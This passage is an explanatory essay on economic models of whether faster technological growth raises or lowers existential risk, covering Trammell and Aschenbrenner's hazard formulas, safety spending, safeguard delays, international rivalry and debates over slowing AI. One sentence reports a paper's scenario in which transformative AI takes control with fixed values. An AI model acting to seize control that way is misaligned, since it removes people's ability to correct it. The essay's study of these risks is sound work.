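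There is no such best rate if ζ is 1 or less. Suppose ζ is 1 and transition risk over the whole stretch is 0.10 at any growth rate. Total risk is then 0.30 at 1% growth, 0.20 at 2% and 0.15 at 4%. Faster growth always lowers the total, but by less and less as the total approaches 0.10.

The safest growth rate can also be very high when ζ is only slightly above 1. Suppose that at 2% growth, state risk and transition risk are each 0.1% a year, as in the table. The safest rate would then be about 1.6% if ζ were 3, 3.2% if ζ were 1.5, and 16% if ζ were 1.1. The last is far faster than the world economy has ever grown for long.

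This helps explain why Trammell and Aschenbrenner concluded in December 2025 that the safest rate may easily be high. In the passage that 2PM quotes, the condition for a finite safest rate is that the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, which here means ζ is above 1. The formula is also consistent with their view that some growth is safer than none wherever there is state risk, since g* is above zero whenever s is.

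The safest growth rate can be above zero but still very slow. If the state risk in the table were a hundred times smaller, the safest rate would be 0.2% a year. The result also depends on there being a safer state to reach, which the illustration assumes.

Slower progress is safer whenever growth is above g*, and nothing in the formula makes that unusual, so 2PM goes too far in concluding that slower progress is safer only under extremely narrow conditions. A similar problem affects an argument that *Book Review*, an online review of *Existential Risk and Growth*, credits to Trammell. The argument is that if growth is more or less inevitable, and it always affects risk in the same direction but nobody knows which, people might as well speed it up. In the table, however, the effect changes direction at 2%.

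Whether the world is below or above the safest growth rate depends on the exponent ζ and the ratio of state risk to transition risk, not on the size of the total. A small acceleration lowers the total if yearly state risk is more than (ζ−1) times yearly transition risk. In the exchange with Rice, Trammell guessed that about 0.8 percentage points of a 1% risk per century came from things that already existed. If the other 0.2 points were transition risk, a small acceleration would lower the total for any ζ below 5, and with ζ at 2 the safest growth rate would be twice the current one. If the two shares were swapped, a small acceleration would raise the total for any ζ above 1.25, and with ζ at 2 the safest rate would be half the current one.

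The safest growth rate can also change along the way. Suppose the stretch in the table has two halves, each covering a log-distance of 1. The first half has high state risk and fairly safe experiments (s = 0.0016 and p = 1), and the second has low state risk and dangerous experiments (s = 0.0004 and p = 4). The best constant growth rate is still 2%, with a total risk of 0.20. But growing at 4% through the first half and 1% through the second lowers the total to 0.16 and raises the chance of survival from 81.9% to 85.2%. The whole journey takes 125 years instead of 100, because the faster first half saves 25 years and the slower second half adds 50.

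## When a richer society spends more on safety

The growth rate that minimizes risk is only worth finding if technology eventually leads to a safe state. Thorstad objects that people who believe in a time of perils have given little reason to expect that it will.

Economists have offered a reason why growth might lower existential risk that doesn't depend on any particular invention. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they become willing to pay more for safety. If their safety spending grows fast enough, the hazard rate first rises with technology and then falls. Aschenbrenner called this path the existential risk Kuznets curve, after the environmental Kuznets curve, in which pollution rises as a country industrializes and falls once the country is rich. The economist Nancy Stokey explained the environmental curve in much the same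 way in 1998.

According to *Summary*, an online digest of *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad considers this the best argument for a time of perils but still rejects it. Aschenbrenner's original model ties the risk to consumption, but Thorstad thinks the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. If so, the model is not a strong reason to expect those risks to fall.

### Aschenbrenner's first model

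In the 2019 draft and the 2020 paper, Aschenbrenner divides the economy into two sectors. One makes consumption goods, C. The other makes safety goods, H, which include pollution controls, nuclear treaties and protective equipment for laboratories. The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ · C^ε · H^(−β)

Here δ̄ is a constant, ε (epsilon) measures how strongly consumption raises the hazard, and β (beta) measures how strongly safety goods lower it.

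Suppose the economy doubles in size and the share going to safety stays the same. C and H both double, so the hazard rate is multiplied by 2^(ε−β). Growth therefore lowers the hazard rate if ε is smaller than β and raises it if ε is larger. In the draft's main illustration, ε is 0.4 and β is 0.3, so each doubling raises the hazard rate by about 7%.

Aschenbrenner thinks ε is probably larger than β, because the danger seems to have grown over the past century even though the share of output spent on safety has not fallen. If so, survival depends on moving more and more workers and scientists into safety. People may choose to do this as they grow richer, but good ideas get harder to find, and if ε is too far above β, safety research can't keep up with the danger even when nearly everyone works on safety. The estimates of research productivity that Aschenbrenner cites put the limit on ε somewhere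 between 1.5 and 3 times β. In the draft, he calls it "surprisingly possible" that the real world is beyond this limit, which would make catastrophe inevitable.

When ε is above β but within the limit, faster growth helps. Population growth drives economic growth in this model. In Aschenbrenner's simulation, thirty years of 2% population growth instead of 1% raised the chance of long-run survival from 19.3% to 20.8%. A forty-year boom followed by forty years of zero population growth lowered the chance by about 0.17 percentage points, because it raised the hazard for a while without making society permanently richer.

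These results assume that ε and β never change. If safety technology is weak today but will be powerful later, a society could measure ε far above β and wrongly conclude that it was doomed. People could also lower ε by switching from dangerous products to safer ones without consuming any less. And nobody knows how the yearly chance of extinction has changed, so we can't estimate either exponent from history. The model describes one way that wealth could lead to safety, but it is weak evidence that wealth will do so.

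### A simpler choice between consumption and safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner replaced the two sectors with a single choice in the December 2024 version. The technology level A now stands for the most that people could consume, and x is the share of it that they keep. Actual consumption is

C = A·x

The remaining share, 1 − x, is safety spending. It pays for services such as pandemic detection, and it also includes whatever people give up when a government bans a risky way of producing something. The hazard rate is

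δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β

The exponent α (alpha) measures how quickly the hazard rises with technology if x stays the same, and β now measures how quickly it falls as people keep a smaller share of possible consumption. In the paper's simulation, α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling technology doubles the hazard, and halving x cuts the hazard to a quarter. Safety spending has diminishing returns because β is above 1. Giving up the first tenth of possible consumption removes 19% of the original hazard, and giving up the second removes another 17%.

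The model also requires β to be larger than α. Suppose technology doubles, but people keep consuming the same amount and put the whole gain into safety. Then x halves, and with α = 1 and β = 2, the hazard falls to half its old level (2 × ¼). If β were only 1, the same as α, the hazard would not change. If β were smaller still, people could reduce the hazard only by letting consumption fall toward zero, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard as another way of destroying civilization.

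This condition is an assumption about the world, and much of the argument depends on it. The model explains why a richer society would want to spend more on safety, but it assumes that this spending can reduce risk.

The new formula answers part of Thorstad's objection by having technology raise the hazard directly, so the danger no longer comes only from consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they believe the new model is robust to his criticism. But the formula still implies that people could remove any danger by giving up enough consumption. That is a fair approximation for a risky industrial process that a government can ban, but much less convincing for something like a published method of making a pathogen, which a few people could use however much consumption everyone else gave up.

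### Why the spending starts late

A planner chooses x at every moment to maximize expected well-being over time. The planner is not especially concerned about the distant future. At the simulation's discount rate (ρ) of 2% a year, well-being a century from now counts for about 14% as much as well-being today.

The well-being, or utility, that people get from consumption is

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ)

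where γ is the utility curvature. The units are such that life is barely worth living when C is 1. With γ at 1.5, utility is 1 when C is 4, 1.5 when C is 16 and 1.75 when C is 64. It can never reach 2, however rich people become.

Let v be the value of civilization's future, meaning all the utility that the planner expects, after discounting and after allowing for the chance of catastrophe. If people give up 1% of their consumption, they lose utility in proportion to C^(1−γ). In return, the hazard falls by β percent, which is worth an amount proportional to β·δ·v. The planner starts spending on safety when the benefit catches up with the cost:

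β·δ·v = C^(1−γ)

Early on, safety spending brings less benefit than the consumption it would replace, because the hazard is low and people are poor enough to miss anything they give up. So the planner keeps x at 1, and the hazard rises as fast as technology allows. But growth raises both δ and v and lowers C^(1−γ), so the two benefits must eventually become equal.

In the simulation, possible consumption today is about 9, the hazard rate is about 0.11% a year and v is roughly 70. The benefit of safety spending is therefore 0.15 and the cost is 0.33, so the spending would return less than half of what it cost. Twenty-five years later, consumption is about 15, the hazard rate is 0.18% and v is about 73. The benefit and the cost are now both about 0.26, and safety spending begins.

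### The simulated path

Trammell and Aschenbrenner start their simulation in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and treat year 75 as the present. Technology grows at 2% a year. They chose the constants in the hazard formula so that the hazard would be about 0.1% today and peak around year 100, so the peak 25 years from now is an illustration, not a forecast.

The table shows the approximate path that follows from the model's equations.

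| Years from now | Share of possible consumption kept (x) | Consumption, compared with today | Hazard rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 0.11% |
| 25 | 100% | 1.6 | 0.18% |
| 125 | 29% | 3.5 | 0.11% |
| 225 | 8% | 7.6 | 0.07% |
| 325 | 2.5% | 17 | 0.04% |

In this simulation, the chance of surviving forever, starting from today, is about 65%, compared with 19.3% in the 2019 draft. Both simulations start from a present-day hazard of about 0.1%. The results differ mostly because of how long the danger lasts in each, and neither model has data to settle that.

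Even in the newer simulation, the hazard falls slowly after the peak. In the long run, it falls each year by

(β − α)(γ − 1)g/(β + γ − 1) = (1 × 0.5 × 0.02)/2.5 = 0.004

or 0.4%. At that rate, it takes about 170 years to halve. The hazard doesn't return to today's level until about a century after the peak.

Cumulative risk from today onward is about 0.43, and the 25 years before the peak contribute only 0.035 of that. More than nine-tenths of the risk comes after society has started spending on safety. The time of perils in this model therefore lasts for centuries and continues after that spending begins.

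The sacrifices also grow. After 325 years, people consume only a fortieth of what they could and give up the rest for safety. They are still far richer than people today, because their consumption grows at about 0.8% a year in the long run. It is hard to know what such a society would look like. Most of the sacrifice might be invisible if people made it by agreeing not to use powerful technologies.

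### How much depends on the formula

In the simulation, the planner spends nothing on safety while the hazard is rising. This looks wrong, because both the danger and the effort to reduce it seem to have grown over the past century. Trammell and Aschenbrenner fix this in an appendix by making the very first sacrifices for safety extremely effective. Safety spending then begins early and grows gradually, and the hazard rises and falls smoothly, still declining by 0.4% a year in the long run.

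Another variant in the appendix treats each unit of safety goods as an extra safeguard, so a catastrophe happens only if every safeguard fails. Safety is cheaper in this version. With the same γ and growth rate, the hazard falls by 1% a year in the long run and halves about every 69 years. But this result assumes safeguards fail independently. An accident or attack that defeats one safeguard may well defeat others, and then adding more would help less.

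The appendix also shows that the hazard falls toward zero under a broad range of formulas as long as consumption grows without limit. But it may fall too slowly for survival. If α and β are both 1, for instance, catastrophe is certain even if the planner chooses perfectly.

History can't yet show which formula is closest to the truth. Aschenbrenner warned in 2019 that even a few hundred years of data around the present would probably show only rising risk. While risk is still rising, a world on a Kuznets curve looks the same as one where risk never falls. The experience with pollution is encouraging, but countries could see their air getting dirty and then clean it up, and they can't learn from an extinction in the same way.

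### Why survival depends on utility curvature

Once safety spending has begun, the planner keeps its costs and benefits equal. Rearranging the equation gives the hazard rate:

δ = C^(1−γ)/(β·v)

If γ is above 1, utility has an upper limit, and so does the value of the future, v, which can never exceed 100 in the simulation. As consumption grows, C^(1−γ) shrinks toward zero while v levels off, so the hazard falls exponentially and the total risk is finite.

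If γ is 1, utility has no upper limit and v keeps growing. The hazard still falls, but only in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow for survival to be possible. If γ is below 1, C^(1−γ) grows as people get richer, and v eventually grows at the same rate. The hazard then settles at a constant level above zero, because the planner always gains enough from more consumption to accept some risk of losing everything.

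The table shows what happens in the long run with the simulation's other values unchanged.

| Utility curvature γ | Hazard rate in the long run | Can humanity survive forever? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Stays at 0.5% a year | No |
| 1 | Falls in proportion to 1/t | No |
| 1.5 | Falls by 0.4% of its value a year | Yes |
| 2 | Falls by 0.67% a year | Yes |
| 3 | Falls by 1% a year | Yes |

With γ at 0.5, civilization would last about 200 years on average after the hazard leveled off. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that a society that stagnated at a low and fairly safe level of technology might last much longer.

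Most evidence puts γ above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner take 1.5 as a central estimate from macroeconomics, and the 2019 draft cites research on asset prices, labor supply and saving that also supports a value above 1. But those studies examine choices between consumption levels that exist today. The survival result depends on how people would value consumption tens or hundreds of times higher, possibly including goods nobody has thought of yet. If some of those goods keep adding to the value of life without limit, today's estimate of 1.5 may not hold in the future.

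In this model, a society also has to grow fast enough to survive. Suppose technology keeps improving forever but grows only as a power of time, t^k, instead of exponentially. With the simulation's values, survival is possible only if k is above 5. If k were 4, people would keep getting richer and the hazard would keep falling, but the yearly risks would still add up to an infinite total, so a catastrophe would be certain to happen eventually.

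### What acceleration adds

In their January 2025 slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe two ways faster growth lowers cumulative risk when a planner sets safety policy.

The first is that society spends less time at each level of technology. The ten-year leap described earlier raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points, entirely in this way. Permanently increasing growth from 2% to 4% would at least halve the cumulative risk and raise the chance of survival from 65% to at least 81%.

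The same arithmetic applies with a Kuznets curve, but the hazard eventually falls as society gets richer, so faster growth brings the safer future sooner. At a given moment, a 10% higher technology level raises the hazard by 10% if safety spending hasn't begun. Once it has, the same increase lowers the hazard by about 2%, because the planner spends enough of the extra wealth on safety to more than offset the extra danger.

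The second gain is that expecting faster growth can make the present safer. If people will be better off in the future, losing that future would be worse, so the planner spends more on safety now. In the simulation, once spending has begun, a 5% rise in v leads the planner to cut x by about 2%, and the hazard falls by nearly 4%.

This second gain is limited because v, which is about 73 when the hazard peaks, can never exceed 100. Even if people expected unlimited wealth, v would rise by only 37%, which would lower the hazard by about 22%. The upper limit on utility makes survival possible, but it also limits how much the prospect of a better future can motivate people to protect it.

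If the aim is stricter safety policy, persuading people to care more about the future may work better than making them richer. Late in the simulation, making society permanently 10% richer lowers the hazard by about 2%, while dividing the planner's discount rate by 1.1 lowers it by about 7%. According to the 2024 paper, the two changes would be equally effective at that stage only if γ were 3, with α and β as before. But this comparison doesn't account for how hard each change would be to achieve, and governments have much more experience raising incomes than making voters more patient.

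Trammell and Aschenbrenner stress that growth lowers risk in their model largely because it brings severe regulation sooner, so none of this is an argument against regulation. They also show that speeding up technological progress can remain worthwhile even when people choose to stop increasing their consumption. Under some versions of the hazard formula, the planner's restrictions eventually become so strict that consumption stops growing while technology keeps advancing.

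The results for the planner assume that policy responds as it should, and real governments may fall well short of that. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on AI, growth and extinction, accepts that people who realize the danger will put more effort into safety unless something such as poor coordination prevents them. But it adds that this extra effort may never come if transformative AI takes control with fixed values before anyone learns that consumption raises existential risk.

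The December 2025 version no longer relies on spending alone. In its abstract, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that technological development can indirectly lower risk by bringing forward technological solutions or by making people willing to pay more for safety. The solutions could lower risk even if people never became more cautious, for example when a better vaccine is also cheaper.

### Transition risk with a safety policy

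So far the planner has faced only state risk. Section 4 of the 2024 paper adds transition risk by letting the hazard depend on Ȧ, the speed at which technology advances:

δ = δ̄ · A^α · Ȧ^ζ · x^β

Until the planner starts spending, the earlier condition still holds, and acceleration lowers the total only if the pace exponent ζ is below 1. (This assumes that the acceleration isn't large enough to make spending worthwhile.)

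After spending has begun, the planner reacts to a faster pace by cutting consumption further. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that a brief acceleration then lowers cumulative risk as long as

ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1)

With β at 2 and γ at 1.5, the bound is 5. An acceleration that multiplies the yearly danger many times before any change in policy could still make survival more likely.

Suppose ζ is 2 and technology briefly moves twice as fast. If x stayed the same, the yearly hazard would be four times as high. But the planner cuts x to about 57% of what it would otherwise have been at that level of technology, so the hazard rises to only about 1.3 times its old level. Since society spends half as long at each level of technology, the total risk over that stretch falls by about a third.

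The table gives the results of such a doubling for other values of ζ.

| Pace exponent ζ | Total risk without a policy response | Total risk with the planner's response | Cut in consumption during the acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 times | 0.5 times | None |
| 1 | Unchanged | 0.57 times | 24% |
| 2 | 2 times | 0.66 times | 43% |
| 3 | 4 times | 0.76 times | 56% |
| 5 | 16 times | Unchanged | 75% |

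The last column shows how far the planner would have to cut consumption under the generous bound. When ζ is 5, people would have to give up three-quarters of their consumption just to keep total risk unchanged. That would be a larger fall in living standards than in the Great Depression, imposed deliberately so that technology could advance faster. A government might reasonably prefer to slow technological growth instead.

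A higher γ makes the bound stricter, because each further cut in consumption hurts more and the planner therefore responds less to a sudden increase in danger. Raising γ from 2 to 3 lowers the bound from 3 to 2. In the long run, however, a higher γ makes the hazard fall faster.

### One safety effort for many experiments

The response works so well because, in the formula, giving up consumption once reduces every risk present at the time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example with two risky experiments, where ζ is 1 and β is close to 1. Halving the risk from each experiment requires halving consumption for two periods if they happen one after the other, but for only one period if they happen together. The same safety costs half as much when they happen together, so the planner buys more of it.

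Wastewater monitoring works roughly like this, but equipment that each laboratory needs for itself doesn't. If every safeguard were like the equipment, the case for acceleration would depend on a condition closer to the original one, that ζ be below 1.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their formula exaggerates the advantage of doing things at once. They say they intend the model only to show that a policy response can widen the conditions under which acceleration is safe, to the extent that dangers share safeguards. The bound of 5 shouldn't be read as an estimate of how much speed is safe.

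When technology grows at a steady rate, its speed rises along with its level, so the hazard from both sources grows with α + ζ. Survival without a collapse in consumption therefore also requires β to be larger than α + ζ. If α is 1 and β is 2, as in the simulation, ζ has to be below 1. Higher values of ζ are compatible with survival only if α is lower. For example, setting α to −1 and ζ to 2 would leave the simulated path and the 65% chance of survival unchanged.

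If α is at least −1 and γ is no more than 2, every ζ that allows survival is also below the bound, so a brief acceleration always lowers cumulative risk once safety spending is under way. This is the 2024 paper's strongest result in favor of speed for transition risk, but it doesn't automatically extend to longer accelerations. Faster growth always makes the future more valuable when there is only state risk, but with transition risk it can make the future less valuable by adding danger, which would give the planner less reason to protect it.

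In the main simulation, the planner doesn't start spending on safety for another 25 years, so the bound that applies to a small acceleration today is 1, not 5. People already spend something on safety, so the real world is more like the smoother version of the model. Even in that version, acceleration benefits from policy only if governments tighten their precautions while technology is speeding up, because greater wealth decades later can't reduce the risk of an experiment someone has already run.

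## When safeguards do not keep pace with growth

The planner in the Kuznets-curve models tightens safety policy as soon as it is worthwhile. Real governments often take years to control a new danger, and faster growth may not shorten that delay. Growth may also speed up dangerous technologies more than protective ones. Either problem can cancel the benefit of faster growth or make faster growth harmful.

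### A delay between the danger and the safeguard

A small model shows why the delay matters. It is an illustration, and its numbers are not estimates. Suppose each new technology adds a hazard of h a year until a safeguard arrives L years later, and adds nothing after that. Each technology then contributes h × L to cumulative risk, and N technologies contribute

X = N·h·L

If 100 technologies each carry a hazard of 0.01% a year and the delay is ten years, X is 0.1 and the chance of survival is 90.5%.

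When safeguards always take the same number of years to follow a technology, faster growth does not lower total risk, because speed does not appear in the formula. If one technology arrives each year, about ten lack safeguards at any time, and the hazard is 0.1% a year for roughly a century. If two arrive each year, about twenty lack safeguards, and the hazard is 0.2% a year for roughly half a century, which gives the same total risk.

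This problem does not arise if safeguards arrive at a certain level of technology, whatever the date, as the simplest argument for acceleration assumes. If doubling the speed of development also halves the delay, from ten years to five, X falls to 0.05.

Faster technology would probably shorten only part of a real delay. Suppose researchers need four of the ten years to invent a safeguard, and governments need the other six to pass laws, train inspectors and negotiate with other countries. If doubling the speed halves only the research time, the delay falls to eight years and X to 0.08. X could not fall below 0.06, however fast technology moved. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect growth to bring forward technological solutions, which would shorten the research time but not necessarily the rest.

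Unguarded technologies may also make one another more dangerous, as when an AI system helps someone misuse a biological tool. Suppose the hazard rises with the square of the number of unguarded technologies, and ten of them still produce 0.1% a year. Doubling the speed with a fixed delay leaves twenty unguarded, which produce 0.4% a year for half as long, so X doubles. The table shows the total risk when technology moves twice as fast. At the original speed, X is about 0.10 in both columns.

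| Delay at double speed | X if dangers are separate | X if dangers interact |
|---|---|---|
| Still 10 years | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 8 years | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 5 years | 0.05 | 0.05 |

With the mixed delay of eight years, acceleration lowers total existential risk if the dangers are separate but raises it if they interact. In the second case, doubling the speed lowers total risk only if it also shortens the delay by more than 29%.

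This model also makes the pace exponent ζ more concrete. When dangers are separate, ζ is 1 if the delay is fixed and 0 if the delay is inversely proportional to speed. When dangers interact and the delay is fixed, ζ is 2.

A temporary pause has no effect in the model if the dangers are separate, because each technology still spends ten years without a safeguard. If the dangers interact, a pause lets safeguards catch up, so fewer technologies are without safeguards at any one time. But a ten-year pause halfway through the century would lower X by only about 0.003.

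*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on the ways AI could cause catastrophe, points out that the backlog of unguarded technologies need not keep growing when new ones arrive faster than people can respond to them. In its example, a technology arrives every year and each safeguard takes ten years, yet the backlog levels off at ten. It keeps growing only if the pace keeps rising or the delay gets longer. There may also be no delay if existing restrictions cover the new danger or developers hold back a product until its safeguards are ready.

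Making a technology safe can take decades, as it did in commercial aviation. According to the essay *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), only about one flight in 16 million now has a fatal accident, but it took 50 years for deaths per passenger-kilometer to fall by a factor of about 100. Faster growth might have shortened that time, but it isn't clear by how much. More flights would have given engineers more accidents to learn from each year, but regulators might have needed just as long to write and enforce new rules. The essay argues that institutions adapt too slowly for us to rely on existing systems alone to make AI safe.

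### Speeding up technology alone

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample to their own argument in the 2024 paper. Technology grows as (1 + t)^k and raises the hazard in proportion. Meanwhile, policies and protective tools lower the hazard on a fixed timetable, as 1/(1 + t)². The hazard rate is therefore

δ = (1 + t)^(k−2)

and cumulative risk is 1/(1 − k) if k is below 1. The unit of time is arbitrary. If it is a century, the hazard starts at about 1% a year.

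When k is 0.5, X is 2 and the chance of survival is 13.5%. When k is 0.9, X is 10 and the chance is about one in 22,000. When k is 1 or more, X is infinite and catastrophe is certain, even though the hazard keeps falling as long as k is below 2.

Stagnation gives better odds of survival in this model than any growth does, although it makes catastrophe certain in the simplest model of state risk. If technology stands still, k is 0, X is 1 and the chance of survival is 37%. Survival is possible because the safeguards keep improving even without technological growth.

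The counterexample is consistent with the result for sector-neutral acceleration. The table starts with k at 0.5 and shows what happens if technology, its safeguards or both move along their original paths twice as fast.

| What moves twice as fast | Cumulative risk X | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.00 | 13.5% |
| Technology only | 2.57 | 7.6% |
| Technology and safeguards | 1.00 | 36.8% |
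| Safeguards only | 0.81 | 44.4% |

Speeding up both brings most of the benefit of speeding up the safeguards alone. But a real growth policy may not speed up both. If a subsidy lets companies hire more engineers while the agency that inspects them keeps the same staff, the effect could be closer to the second row.

The same thing can happen with steady exponential growth. Suppose the hazard is 0.1% a year today, and technology raises it by 2% a year while safeguards lower it by 3%. The hazard falls by 1% a year, and X is 0.1. If technology speeds up and raises the hazard by 2.5% a year while safeguards still lower it by 3%, X doubles to 0.2. If technology raises it by 3% a year, the hazard never falls and catastrophe is eventually certain.

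### Why governments spend too little on safety

A planner who saw technology speeding up would speed up safeguards too. Governments have less incentive to do so, partly because safety from extinction is a global public good. A country with 4% of the world's people pays the full cost of its own precautions but receives only about 4% of the benefit.

If we change the planner's rule in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation so that governments count only a tenth of the benefit of safety spending, they start spending about 105 years from now instead of 25. The hazard peaks at about 0.9% a year instead of 0.18%, and the chance of survival falls from 65% to about 10%.

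Acceleration helps even with a policy this bad, because governments still become more cautious as they grow richer. Permanently doubling the growth rate would raise the chance of survival from about 10% to roughly a third. So even if governments spend far too little on safety, it doesn't follow that growth should slow down. It matters more whether they tighten their precautions as technology advances.

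In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley (2024) argue that governments should do much more about catastrophic risk even if only the present generation matters. They think a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk almost as much as one that gave overwhelming weight to future generations. Voters and politicians may also care too little about the distant future, but if Shulman and Thornley are right, that isn't the main obstacle, since governments aren't yet doing what their current citizens' interests require.

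### Rivalry between countries

Shulman had earlier made the more fundamental criticism that Aschenbrenner's model treats safety policy as a single decision by the whole world, which he called "assuming away approximately all of the problem." He made it in a 2020 reply, which another user quoted in the comments on Aschenbrenner's forum post.

Shulman pointed out that a world that made decisions collectively would have no nuclear arsenals. After SARS, it would have invested enough in disease surveillance and protective equipment to stop COVID-19. It would also spend far more on renewable energy research and AI safety. But real countries compete, and the fear of conquest can lead them to build dangerous technology however much their citizens consume.

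An example shows why wealth may not help. Suppose two rival countries are each deciding whether to deploy a dangerous weapon. Each deployment adds about a 1% chance of destroying both countries. A country that deploys alone gains 10% of the value of its future, and its rival loses 10%. Each country does better by deploying, whatever the other does, so both deploy and end up with a risk of about 2% and no advantage over each other.

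If both countries become rich enough that their futures are worth ten times as much, each one's expected loss from a 1% chance of destruction grows tenfold, but so does its loss from falling behind. Both therefore still deploy. They would be better off with an agreement not to deploy, but growth alone gives them no way to enforce one.

Caring more about the future may not help either, because it also makes people care more about who will control that future. While the United States was the only nuclear power, some scientists advocated a preemptive war, partly because they feared long-lasting totalitarian rule. Companies can face similar pressures. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model in which firms in a large enough market race to build highly capable AI even though they expect to be worse off if they succeed.

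Rivalry doesn't explain every danger, so "approximately all" seems too strong. A richer country might still pay for safer laboratories, for example, if accidents would mostly harm its own people. But where rivalry is the main cause of danger, there is little reason to expect growing wealth to eventually reduce risk, as a Kuznets curve would predict. Acceleration could then make the world safer only if new technology removed the danger or helped rivals cooperate.

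### Whether safe AI needs more years than unsafe AI

The computer engineer Wei Dai has argued that slower growth would give people more time to deal with the risks of AI, because safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI and gets less effort. Rice raised this argument in the same comments.

These two facts alone don't show that slowing down would help. If unsafe AI is 25 years away and safe AI is 50, halving the speed of all research makes them 50 and 100 years away, and unsafe AI still comes first. Slower growth can change the order only if some safety work takes a fixed number of years no matter how rich the world is. Persuading more researchers to work on safety might be an example.

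Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, gave another reason in the 2013 post *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*. FAI stands for "Friendly AI," meaning AI that reliably has good goals and keeps them as it improves itself. Yudkowsky thought that building it would require a long series of insights, each depending on earlier ones, while unsafe AI could more easily come from pieces that different teams developed at the same time and would benefit more from raw computing power. Growth provides more researchers and faster computers, but it doesn't add time for work that must be done in sequence. *Economic growth and parallelization of work* explains that safety work would therefore be at a disadvantage in a faster economy.

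Suppose unsafe AI takes 1,000 researcher-years of work, which forty researchers share equally and finish in 25 years. Suppose safe AI needs twenty insights, each of which takes a year and depends on the one before, so it arrives first, after 20 years. If growth doubles the number of researchers, unsafe AI arrives in 12.5 years, and safe AI comes first only if growth also shortens the safety work by more than 37.5%.

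Yudkowsky wrote that he would prefer unsafe AI to arrive in 2055 instead of 2035. He asked whether a conscientious person should avoid opportunities to speed up the world economy. He did not recommend a campaign to slow it down, which he thought would have very little effect.

One commenter objected that institutions such as peer review already help mathematicians divide up work that seems naturally sequential. Another pointed out that semiconductor research already has plenty of money and safety research has very little, so extra wealth might speed up safety research more. A third thought a stagnating democracy might take greater technological risks to get its economy growing again. A fourth counted the separate claims the argument needs and put the chance that all of them were true below 1%. Yudkowsky replied that anyone can make an event look improbable by listing enough supposed requirements,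 and that even a moon landing would have failed such a test. His reply is a reasonable defense against the low estimate, but it isn't evidence that safety work is more sequential than other AI research.

The argument also depends on what safety research involves. Yudkowsky expected it to be more mathematical than other AI research and to gain less from computing power. But much of today's safety work is testing and examining existing models, so better models and faster computers help it too. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists a related objection to slowing down, that safety work may be most useful just before someone builds a dangerous system. In that case, the best strategy might be to get as close to that point as possible and then pause to work on safety.

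Gan offers a newer version of the case for taking time, in which the same computing power can either advance AI or make it safer. Safety knowledge builds up each month and protects against later models. In Gan's scenario, the most advanced model would be about 57 times as dangerous as a proposed monthly limit allows, so safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times. This research would take at least 17 months even with all of a lab's computing power. Development at full speed takes 18 months, but the lab spends only 5% of its computing power on safety in that time.

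Gan then allows the lab to finish up to twelve months late. Safety research must be at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes for any plan to meet both the limit and the deadline. One plan is to work only on safety first, then develop AI at the original speed. At the lowest productivity that makes this plan work, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed in the main scenario. But nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides, and Gan bases the figures on the judgments of one forecasting group.

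The benefit also depends on people using the delay for safety work. Alex HT replied to Rice that the effort spent on safety matters more than the time available, so extra time may not help a poor and reckless society.

### Changing the order instead of the speed

If protective work is too slow compared with dangerous work, changing the speed of the whole economy is an indirect solution. A more direct one is differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. In the counterexample, doubling only the speed of safeguards raises the chance of survival from 13.5% to 44.4%. In the model with a ten-year delay and separate dangers, halving the delay halves the total risk, whatever the speed of technology.

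*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* compares this approach to mainstream climate policy, which uses separate policies to promote economic growth and renewable energy. The degrowth movement doubts that the two goals can be separated and wants growth itself to slow. The paper favors the mainstream approach for science too, but notes that it works only if separate policies can reduce the risks.

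The order in which technologies arrive can matter even if the world ends up with all of them. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, gives the example of an effective missile shield, which would have very different consequences if it came before several countries deployed large numbers of intercontinental missiles than if it came afterward.

It may be hard to tell which technologies are protective. Nielsen quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques are so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs." Brain-computer interfaces, for instance, might help people resist a hostile AI but could also be misused in new ways. Von Neumann's "never" seems too strong, because monitoring wastewater for new diseases and making better masks could reduce the danger from a pandemic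 without giving much help to someone trying to start one.

Nielsen also worries about "recipes for ruin," his term for cheap, simple instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. There may be no practical defense against some of them, in which case the only protection would be to avoid the research that leads to them. In the delay model, the safeguard for such a technology would never arrive, so even one would add the same hazard every year and make catastrophe certain eventually. Speeding up protective research would therefore not be enough.

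### How bad policy would have to be

Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy can reverse their result, but they argue that slowing technology lowers cumulative risk only if the policy failure is "severe and lasting enough" to outweigh the benefit of bringing future safety efforts forward.

Their simulation allows a rough estimate of this effect. If policy responds to the ten-year leap described earlier, the chance of survival rises by about 0.7 percentage points. If governments instead keep to the schedule for tightening restrictions that they would have chosen without the leap, technology is 22% more advanced at every date, and so the hazard is 22% higher. Cumulative risk then rises from 0.43 to about 0.53, and the chance of survival falls from 65% to 59%. This loss is more than eight times the gain when policy responds.

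If governments stay on the old timetable for a while and then completely catch up, the leap raises total risk only if they take more than about 45 years to catch up. The leap may therefore reduce total risk even after decades of bad policy, which supports Trammell and Aschenbrenner's reply, at least when technology adds only state risk and the danger lasts for centuries.

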